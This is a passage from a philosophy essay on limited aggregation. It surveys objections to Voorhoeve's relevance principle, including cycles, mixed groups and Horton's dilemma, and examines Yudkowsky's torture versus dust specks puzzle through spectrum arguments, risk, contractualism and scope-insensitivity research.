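The fourth clause needs a test for which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks the rescuer to imagine being each person in turn, with as much concern for oneself as morality permits. Suppose that I could use my own resources either to save myself from paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. I may save myself, though saving the stranger would be admirable, so my claim is relevant to the stranger's. I may not cure my own headache rather than save the stranger, so a claim to headache relief is irrelevant. When the many face only headaches, everyone would favour saving the person who is dying, even with the self-concern morality permits. When they face paraplegia, their permitted points of view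 conflict with that of the dying person, and the rescuer may add up the claims.

This resembles Taurek's argument from what David may do for himself, which Parfit answered by saying that such permissions belong only to the person who would bear the loss. But Voorhoeve uses the permission only to determine whether the claims of people facing paraplegia count when there are many of them. On his view, a rescuer choosing between one stranger's life and another's legs must save the life, because it is the stronger claim, whereas Taurek would have allowed either. Parfit's reply therefore does not refute Voorhoeve's principle, but it does raise the question of why a permission to favour oneself should affect an impartial rescuer's sums at all.

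Steuwer argues in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that if a man could not justify curing his own headache instead of saving a life, even when giving his own interests as much extra weight as he is allowed, he can hardly complain when an impartial rescuer doesn't cure it either. This is persuasive when his headache is the only one. A utilitarian will reply that it doesn't show what to do about a billion headaches, because a duty to bear one headache for a stranger's life might lapse if a billion other people had to bear one too.

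John Halstead raises a related objection in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016), arguing that the test compares people one at a time, which is appropriate only if one has already rejected adding. Voorhoeve replies that the test is for people who already give pairwise comparison some weight, and that it identifies which departures from pairwise comparison are most serious. He never meant it to prove that pairwise comparison matters. Halstead also suspects that Voorhoeve built the test to get the answers he wanted. Voorhoeve responds that judgments about cases may support a principle that in turn explains them. That is a reasonable way to do ethics, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the judgment about headaches.

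*On the Moral Importance of Numbers, Relevance and the Workings of Non-Aggregative Reasoning* objects that Voorhoeve takes up people's points of view one at a time, whereas the philosopher Thomas Nagel, on whom he draws, wanted the rescuer to take them up all at once. Suppose that a death has strength 100 and paralysis 60, and that permitted self-concern doubles the strength of one's own claim. If the rescuer takes up only the point of view of a person facing paralysis, that person's claim rises to 120 and beats 100. If the rescuer takes up both points of view at once, both claims double, the comparison is 120 to 200, and everyone agrees on saving the life, however many people face paralysis. Voorhoeve could answer that we ordinarily think a person may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, even though the stranger cares just as much about staying alive, so the permission already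 takes the stranger's self-concern into account.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects on more practical grounds that public health systems treat minor ailments with money that could have saved lives, and few people protest. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments occasionally turn serious, and that covering them may make citizens willing to pay more into the system. There was a public outcry in Oregon, where the budget really was fixed, when officials in 1990 ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

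### A cycle among three options

The principle can rank options in a circle. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim. The strengths in this example are invented.

| Option | People saved | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Y | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Z | 5 | 35 | 175 |

If only X and Y are available, Y wins by 120 to 100. If only Y and Z are available, 35 is more than half of 60, so Z wins by 175 to 120. But if only X and Z are available, 35 is less than half of 100, so Z's five claims do not count and X wins. So Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. When all three are available, the claim of 100 makes Z's claims irrelevant, and the rescuer should choose Y.

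Voorhoeve answers, following John Broome, that Z is really two options, because saving the five when their claims are relevant is morally different from saving them when their claims are irrelevant. The ranking then runs from Z with relevant claims, through Y and X, down to Z with irrelevant claims, so there is no cycle. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, accepts this kind of reply and argues that even utilitarians need it. Suppose other people's happiness favours giving a prize to A over B, B over C and A over C, but C would be so miserable at losing to A that C should win when A is the only rival. A utilitarian's choices between pairs then form a cycle too, unless losing to A counts as part of the option.

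Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's answer fails. One worry about cyclic choices is that they can be exploited. Suppose a helper has settled on X and can switch to Y, then from Y to Z, then from Z back to X, for a small fee each time and with only two options open at each step. If she must do the right thing even at a small cost to herself, she has to pay for every switch and ends up back at X, having lost three fees. Describing Z as two options does not recover them. She could avoid the loss by treating the whole series as one choice and staying with Y, but Privitera notes that some philosophers think foresight would not protect her.

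Defenders could instead question the principles about series of choices that make this look irrational. Wu does so in *Aggregation and Reductio*, in reply to a similar argument by Joe Horton, and says that such principles also conflict with intuitions about a person's freedom to favour their own interests. Mann (2026) argues in *The Relevance View* that in choices among several options, defenders must treat a claim as a reason to choose one option *rather than another*. The five claims in Z would then be reasons to choose Z rather than Y, but not rather than X.

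The rescuer should choose Y if X is available and Z if it is not. So she has to find out whether she can save the person facing 100, which is also odd, because she will not save that person either way. Voorhoeve compares this to a case involving a promise. You would rather live alone than give your spare room to an asylum seeker, and you are allowed to. Then a friend to whom you once promised the room asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to be alone, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker, which you would prefer to hosting your friend. So it matters whether your friend has asked, even though your friend will not get the room. The example shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, but it relies on your preferences about your home, and an impartial rescuer has no such preferences to appeal to.

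### Mixed groups

So far everyone in a group has faced the same harm. Tomlin thinks the worst problems appear when members of the same group face different harms, because "the strongest competing claim" could then mean either the strongest claim in the whole choice or only the strongest on the other side. The strengths from the table show what goes wrong on each reading.

On one version of limited aggregation, a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim in either group. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either five people with claims of 35 or two people with claims of 60. All the claims count, and the boat heads for the five because their claims total 175 against 120. The crew then learn that a sixth person, in the same place as the five, is dying and has a claim of 100. Claims below 50 no longer count, so the total for the larger group falls to 100. The crew must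 now turn round and rescue the two, although they would have rescued the five if the dying person had not been with them.

We could instead compare each claim only with those on the other side. Suppose one person has a claim of 100 and two others have claims of 60 each, so we should save the two. Then someone with a claim of 35 joins the one, and a billion people with claims of 35 join the two. The newcomer's claim counts because it is close enough to 60, the strongest claim on the other side, but the billion claims don't count because 35 is too far below 100. The claims that count now total 135 for the first group and 120 for the second, so we should save the first group.

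Respect for the person with most at stake cannot explain this second result. If letting that person die to save the two was respectful, letting the same person die to save the two and a billion others can hardly be disrespectful. Tomlin tries more complicated rules and finds that under them, too, a group can go unsaved because someone has joined it.

### Horton's dilemma

Horton extended the attack in *Always Aggregate* (2018). Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates Horton's argument with four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Two claims at one level equal one claim at the next level up, and a claim counts against claims up to two levels above it. Four lost limbs therefore equal a death, and four lost fingers equal a case of paraplegia, but no number of lost fingers outweighs a death.

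| First group | Second group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Second |
| 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | Second |
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | First |
| 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs | First |

Suppose a hospital merges its wards, so that the death and the 100 paraplegias are on one side and the five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers are on the other. Combining the top two rows suggests preventing the lost limbs and fingers, while combining the bottom two suggests preventing the death and the paraplegias.

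On the first horn of the dilemma, the hospital saves the second side. The choice might have begun as one between a dying patient and 1,000 people losing fingers, with the hospital about to save the dying patient. Then 100 people facing paraplegia joined the dying patient, only five people losing limbs joined the others, and the hospital switched to saving the others. Hart agrees that no acceptable view can have this result. On the second horn, the hospital saves the first side, and so saves two groups that would each have lost in the top two rows.

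Hart recommends saving the first side. He points out that every limited aggregationist who accepts the four verdicts must reject the principle that two winning groups still win when combined, since both ways of combining the rows lead to the same final choice. He thinks that principle has exceptions anyway. One bookend is worth little without the other, and a football team can have the better player in every position and still lose because its players don't play well together. Similarly, in the hospital, a dying patient's presence changes whether lost fingers count.

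Hart is right that this is not a separate problem for limited aggregation, since it follows from judgments its defenders already accept. But Horton can fairly reply that although we understand why bookends belong together, he doubts the very claim that a death affects the moral weight of a finger.

### Balancing claims one at a time

Aart van Gils and Tomlin developed a version of the view that takes claims in order of strength. Starting with the strongest claim, we check whether relevant claims on the other side match it. If they do, we set the matched claims aside and move to the strongest one left. In the lifeboat case, the two claims of 60 match the claim of 100, and the five claims of 35 can then settle the case in favour of their own group, so the crew need not turn round. But the result can depend on the order of matching. If we match the five lost limbs in Horton's case against the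 death first, the 1,000 lost fingers can then outweigh the 100 paraplegias, which is the first horn again.

If Kamm is right about her case, the method gives the wrong answer there too. A's life and B's life match, so C's sore throat determines which of them is saved. Van Gils and Tomlin are willing to accept this. Steuwer balances claims in a similar way, but lets anyone with a strong claim veto claims irrelevant to it if counting them would mean that the person is not saved. A can therefore veto the sore throat. When the billion join the two, the dying person can veto all the claims of 35 on both sides, and the two still win by 120 to 100. In Horton's case, the dying patient can veto the fingers. Hart nevertheless argues that Steuwer's view does not entirely escape the first horn.

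In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (2022), Hart raises another difficulty. Suppose that saving B would also save a hundred people from each losing a hand, and that lost hands are too minor to outweigh a life. Hart thinks the hands should still break the tie between A and B, though a sore throat should not. Under Steuwer's rule, A could veto the hands too. Hart's solution is to require less strength for a claim to break a tie than to count against a life. When the hands break the tie, A loses an equal chance of rescue, which is less than losing a rescue that A would otherwise have been owed. This is a natural development of Kamm's point about what an even chance is worth to A, though it requires a second threshold.

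### A fixed threshold

Another way to avoid the cycles is to decide which claims are relevant without comparing them with one another. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a fixed threshold based on what people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life. Claims above the threshold always count against each other, and claims below it never count against those above. In the table of invented strengths, a threshold of 50 would exclude Z's claims whether or not X was available, and a threshold of 30 would always include them, so neither produces a cycle. But Liao and Lim place even the loss of a finger above their threshold, so enough lost fingers could outweigh a death. A fixed threshold also separates harms just above it from harms just below it, however similar they are, so it is clearly open to a spectrum argument.

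Wu, in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, thinks that any compromise between always adding up harms and never doing so is unstable. He imagines a googol of people, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, who must each wait a few extra minutes for a show because of a careless stage manager. Nobody's life is at stake. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about it are badly wrong, and we have little reason to trust our intuition that one person's life should come before the delay. If it matters little even when no stronger claim competes with it, that suggests that harms to different people never add up. Wu is baffled by the possible reply that the delay's importance depends on the alternatives, since a leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table even if the leak is not worth fixing.

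Voorhoeve can reply that his principle is about whom to help, not how bad an outcome is. Like Parfit in 1978, he can allow that the delay is a terrible outcome even though nobody waiting has an urgent claim. He would then have to explain why our reaction to the dying person is reliable when our reaction to the delay is so mistaken.

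## Fifty years of torture or a vast number of dust specks

In October 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted a puzzle online that involves vastly more people than Wu's googol of theatregoers. *Torture vs. Dust Specks* offers a choice between one person being horribly tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a speck of dust in the eye, which irritates them for a fraction of a second before they blink it away. Neither will happen to the person choosing, and the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes.

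The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation for writing very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. A tower of only four 3s gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

One reader of the post tried to estimate how many specks would be as bad as the torture, assuming that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds. Correcting a slip in the reader's arithmetic gives roughly 8 × 10^15 specks, or about a million for everyone now alive. The assumptions hardly matter, because the post imagines so many specks that they would still be worse than the torture if the estimate were too low by a factor of a googol, provided that specks in different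 eyes add up.

Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but didn't say what it was. Many readers chose the specks. The economist Robin Hanson commented that the obvious answer was torture, all else equal, and that he was pretty sure Yudkowsky agreed. Paul Gowder, a legal and political theorist, objected that this answer depends on three disputed claims: that we can add up pleasures and pains across different people and times, that they all lie on one scale, and that we ought to choose the world with more pleasure and less pain. He thought almost nobody who had seriously considered these questions believed all three.

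Hanson was right about Yudkowsky, who defended his choice in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). He agreed with Gowder that his view rests on intuitions, because he thinks every moral argument does. One of his intuitions is that the value of saving a life does not depend on how many people are alive elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He also rejected the idea that torture belongs to a higher tier of badness that no number of lesser harms can reach. Almost anything we do slightly changes somebody's risk of something terrible, he argued, so if the higher tier always came first, lesser harms such as specks would never affect a decision.

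### From scalding water to a warm bath

Another reader of the 2007 post pointed out that you can reach Hanson's answer without any theory of pleasure and pain, through a spectrum argument, which is a series of comparisons that each look obvious. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a version with two premises in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026). The first, Replacement, is that things get worse if some suffering becomes very slightly less intense but affects 100,000 times as many people. The second, Transitivity, is that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is also worse than the third.

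His example uses hot water and a smaller multiplier. Suppose one person is in water at 200 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit, and that this is torture. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would surely be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse again. Reaching 100 degrees, the temperature of a warm bath, takes 10,000 steps and ends with 100^10,000, or 10^20,000, people. Somewhere before the end, the water is only mildly uncomfortable. By transitivity, a large enough crowd in that water is worse than one person in scalding water. Even the four-level tower of 3s is far larger than 10^20,000, so 3^^^3 is large enough to allow many further steps from uncomfortable water to a speck of dust.

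The argument concerns only which outcome is worse, so it doesn't depend on Gowder's claim about which world we ought to choose. It does depend on part of his claim about adding, because Replacement assumes that more victims make an outcome worse. Taurek would presumably object to the first step by asking for whom the second outcome is worse. Most people who choose the specks think that a hundred people in agony is worse than one, so they have to find a fault in a later step.

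### Where the series could break

One option is to deny Replacement and say that there is a threshold where a pain just above it is worse than any number of pains just below it. Bentham's Bulldog finds this incredible because pains just on either side of the threshold feel almost the same, and he makes it harder to accept by varying how long the pains last.

Replacing a ten-minute pain just above the threshold with 100,000 pains of the same intensity, each one second shorter, seems to make things worse. After 599 such steps, there are 10^2,995 pains, each lasting one second. Replacing each of these with a ten-minute pain just below the threshold also seems to make things worse, since each victim suffers almost as intensely for 600 times as long. If so, enough pains below the threshold are worse than the original pain above it. To keep the threshold, one must say either that shortening a pain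 by one second can matter more than multiplying its victims by any number, or that a barely noticeable drop in intensity can matter more than ten minutes of suffering.

A reader of the essay replied that nature has many thresholds. A trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot do what one gamma ray does to an electron, and a dust speck triggers different nerve fibres from those that carry severe pain. The difference in nerve fibres suggests a less arbitrary place for the break. But hot water starts to hurt well before it becomes torture, so a threshold at the onset of pain would make one brief, mild scald worse than 3^^^3 specks. Moving the threshold up towards torture avoids that result but again puts two nearly identical agonies on opposite sides of the break.

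Ruth Chang (2021) offers a subtler way to break the series in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. She discusses Parfit's argument that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, but she thinks her answer also works for series of pains. In her view, two things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. In some zone of the series, each outcome is on a par with the one before it, so the chain of "worse than" breaks, though we may not know exactly where the zone begins or ends.

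If outcomes can be on a par, no pain in the sequence has to be infinitely worse than the next. But anyone who thinks that *no* number of specks could be worse than torture must still accept that, at some step, the slightly milder pain is never the worse outcome, however many people suffer it. If a hundred times as many victims only puts two outcomes on a par, a million or a googol times as many might make the milder pain worse. If some multiplier did so at every step, transitivity would imply that some number of specks is worse than torture.

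One can also accept that every speck is bad but deny that each one adds the same amount of badness. If the first has a badness of 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, even infinitely many specks add up to no more than 2. Bentham's Bulldog asks why the badness of a speck in one person's eye should depend on whether people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. If the same rule applied to deaths, preventing the thousandth death in a disaster would have almost no value, so defenders of the proposal need a reason to apply it only to trivial harms.

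### Worse at every step, but not worse overall

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin accept the steps but deny that "worse than" is transitive. They hold that every stage can be worse than the one before it even if the last is not worse than the first.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that this conflicts with a natural way of comparing combinations. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and that none of them affects the value of the others. If we compare A and B together with B and C together by matching A against B and B against C, the first pair is better in both places. But if we match A against C and B against itself, the second pair is better, so each pair comes out better than the other. He also makes the familiar objection that people with cyclical preferences can be exploited.

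Chang doubts that there is a relation of being "better, all things considered", as opposed to better in a particular respect, such as justice or well-being. She argues that even if Rachels and Temkin have found a relation that is not transitive, they still have to solve the puzzle for the ordinary relation, which is transitive.

The most awkward problem for people who give up transitivity to avoid a sharp break is that they get one anyway. The argument is Theron Pummer's, and Bentham's Bulldog mentions it briefly. It compares each stage of the hot water series directly with the single person at 200 degrees, so it doesn't rely on transitivity. Enough people in water at 199.99 degrees are worse than that one person, but no number of people in slightly uncomfortable water is. Somewhere between the two there must be a temperature at which enough people can outweigh the one, while no number can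 if the water is a hundredth of a degree cooler.

If every answer has an unwelcome consequence, we need a way to choose among them. Bentham's Bulldog trusts general principles more than judgments about cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so a single counterexample is weak evidence against it. That is a good reason not to abandon a principle too quickly. But "no number of trivial harms outweighs a terrible one" is also a general principle, and it covers as many cases as Replacement does, so we can't use this argument to choose between them.

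### Hoping for the torture

Someone who would choose the specks over the torture can also accept both premises and agree that the specks are the worse outcome. That does not settle what we owe to the person facing torture, whose claim may be more urgent, as Parfit suggested in 1978. This view avoids every problem about thresholds of badness. But consequentialists cannot accept it, and the difficulty returns in choices about whom to help, where limited aggregation can produce cycles.

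The distinction between outcomes and claims also fits Yudkowsky's question imperfectly, because he asked which event we would *prefer*. Suppose nobody can intervene and chance will decide between the two. Someone who believes the specks are the worse outcome should presumably hope for the torture. But many people who would refuse to choose the torture would be just as unwilling to hope for it, and the distinction does not explain that unwillingness.

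### A tiny risk for everybody

Readers of the 2007 post soon turned the puzzle into a question about risk, asking whether you would rather have a speck in your eye or a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. Nearly everyone takes far greater risks than that to avoid minor nuisances. One reader suggested that blinking once more to keep a speck out raises your chance of being captured by a sadist by more than 1 in 3^^^3. If all 3^^^3 people prefer the gamble to the speck and take it, on average one of them will be tortured.

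Bentham's Bulldog presents a related argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who is not a utilitarian. In one galaxy, we can either save everyone on a planet from stubbing a toe or have a 1 in *N* chance of preventing one torture, where *N* is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better, and what happens in distant galaxies should not affect that. So if *N* galaxies face the same choice, preventing the stubbed toes seems better in all of them, even though the alternative would prevent one torture on average. *N* independent chances of 1 in *N* give only about a 63% chance of preventing any torture. But with ten times as many galaxies, the chance of preventing none falls to about 1 in 22,000, so the uncertainty doesn't much help those who think one torture is worse than any number of specks.

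These arguments are most difficult for anyone who thinks torture is infinitely worse than a speck, because that person has to refuse the gamble. They also divide contractualists. As Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, *ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act and discount a complaint by the probability of the harm. *Ex post* contractualists look at what will happen to somebody, even if nobody can yet tell who.

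Suppose that a wheel will select exactly one of the 3^^^3 people for torture unless all of them get specks. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint against torture is divided by 3^^^3, because they have only a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of being selected. That leaves it much weaker than a complaint against a speck they are sure to get, so the view favours the wheel. But if we know that the victim will be Jones, his complaint counts in full and the view favours the specks. A theory designed to stop trivial benefits to many people from outweighing one person's agony therefore lets them do so when a lottery picks the victim.

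*Ex post* contractualists can reply that somebody is certain to be tortured, and that not knowing who it will be doesn't weaken that person's complaint. Steuwer tests this reply with Otsuka's cases, in which a government must either let Bob Johnson lose a leg or expose forty million Californians to a danger that will kill exactly one of them. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg even if a random wheel picks the Californian. If each Californian instead faces an independent risk of 1 in forty million, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. Steuwer suggests that *ex post* contractualists should then discount by 37% the complaint of whoever would fare worst. In Yudkowsky's case, the discount would make no practical difference, since 63% of a complaint against fifty years of torture is still vastly stronger than a complaint against a speck.

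The drawback of the *ex post* view is that it forbids a gamble that everyone would accept. It may also rule out ordinary activities, such as driving to a football match, that bring small pleasures to so many people that one of them will almost certainly be seriously harmed.

Steuwer takes a middle position. If a genetic condition already determines which Californian will die, that person has a full complaint even though no one knows who it is. If the wheel is truly random, no one faces more than a tiny chance, and the government may use it. Applied to the specks, his view would protect a victim whose fate is already fixed but allow a truly random torture lottery. The distinction is principled, but the 3^^^3 people and whoever has to choose may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

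### What Taurek, Scanlon and Voorhoeve would say

None of the three discusses Yudkowsky's case in the works described earlier, so we have to infer their answers. Taurek would deny that the specks add up to anything comparable to torture, because no one suffers more than one speck. In 2026 a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's essay made almost the same point, calling a trillion specks in a trillion eyes "a trillion isolated events". Parfit's reply, that those who add up pains never said anyone feels the total, still applies.

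Taurek's rejection of sums does not by itself require us to spare the person facing torture. It removes a reason to prevent the specks, but it does not create a duty to prevent the greater pain, and Taurek thought a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. If Parfit was right that Taurek thought we need not bear even a minor pain to relieve a stranger's agony, Taurek's principle would permit either choice. He would probably still have spared the victim, since he was willing to prevent a much greater loss when the person facing the smaller one ought to want that too, as anyone facing a speck should.

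Scanlon's 2025 view gives a firmer answer. He doubts that we need to consider a stranger's momentary enjoyment when someone else is in great pain, and a momentary irritation is surely no more relevant. The specks would therefore not count, and the victim could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the torture. Voorhoeve's principle also favours the victim, because no one could justify refusing to bear a speck to save a stranger from fifty years of torture. He would probably say the same about the lottery, since Steuwer lists Voorhoeve's paper with Marc Fleurbaey on the *ex post* side.

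Scanlon and Voorhoeve could both grant that the specks are a worse outcome, but Taurek could not. He avoids the spectrum argument only because he also refuses to say that it is worse for a hundred people to be in scalding water than for one.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog suspect that people prefer the specks because of scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern to change little when the number affected changes greatly. Yudkowsky cites research in which people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another study, from Israel, people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight that included the child, though the sum needed was the same. He concludes that the brain doesn't multiply. Bentham's Bulldog relies on a finding that people will pay about as much to save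 2,000 birds as 200,000.

The bird study is Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. The researchers told shoppers at two malls in Atlanta that migratory waterfowl were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds. Each shopper was given only one of three figures for the number of birds dying.

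| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds in the region, as described to shoppers | Mean payment | Median payment | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by a tenth and left the median unchanged. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It expected the government to use surveys of this kind to calculate damages, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass the test, and the researchers deny that Exxon influenced the design.

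The results do not show that anyone believed 2,000 birds mattered as much as 200,000, because no shopper compared the two numbers. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, points out in a foreword to the 2010 edition that people in ordinary markets can see the alternatives side by side. The shoppers also saw percentages that were small in every version. Still, the pattern of answers as a whole is hard to defend, and limited aggregation does not justify it. Limited aggregation restricts adding only when the harms are unequal. One bird's death is as bad as another's, so a limited aggregationist should count them all and conclude that saving 200,000 is much better.

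A defender of the specks can therefore condemn the shoppers' answers without inconsistency, but this does not show that the judgment about specks has a better source. People may fail to grasp how many specks there are, then find a principle that fits their reaction. The same could be true of Replacement, since the hot water series soon involves crowds that nobody can picture. But judging Replacement only requires us to compare one crowd with another a hundred times its size, which is easier than grasping 3^^^3.

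Voorhoeve's survey offers some evidence against the charge, since most respondents said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. If they had ignored numbers, one would expect the same answer about both. However, a handful of cases of paraplegia might be enough to outweigh a death, and people can imagine a handful. If it takes billions of headaches, people who cannot imagine billions would give the answers Voorhoeve found, even if headaches do add up.
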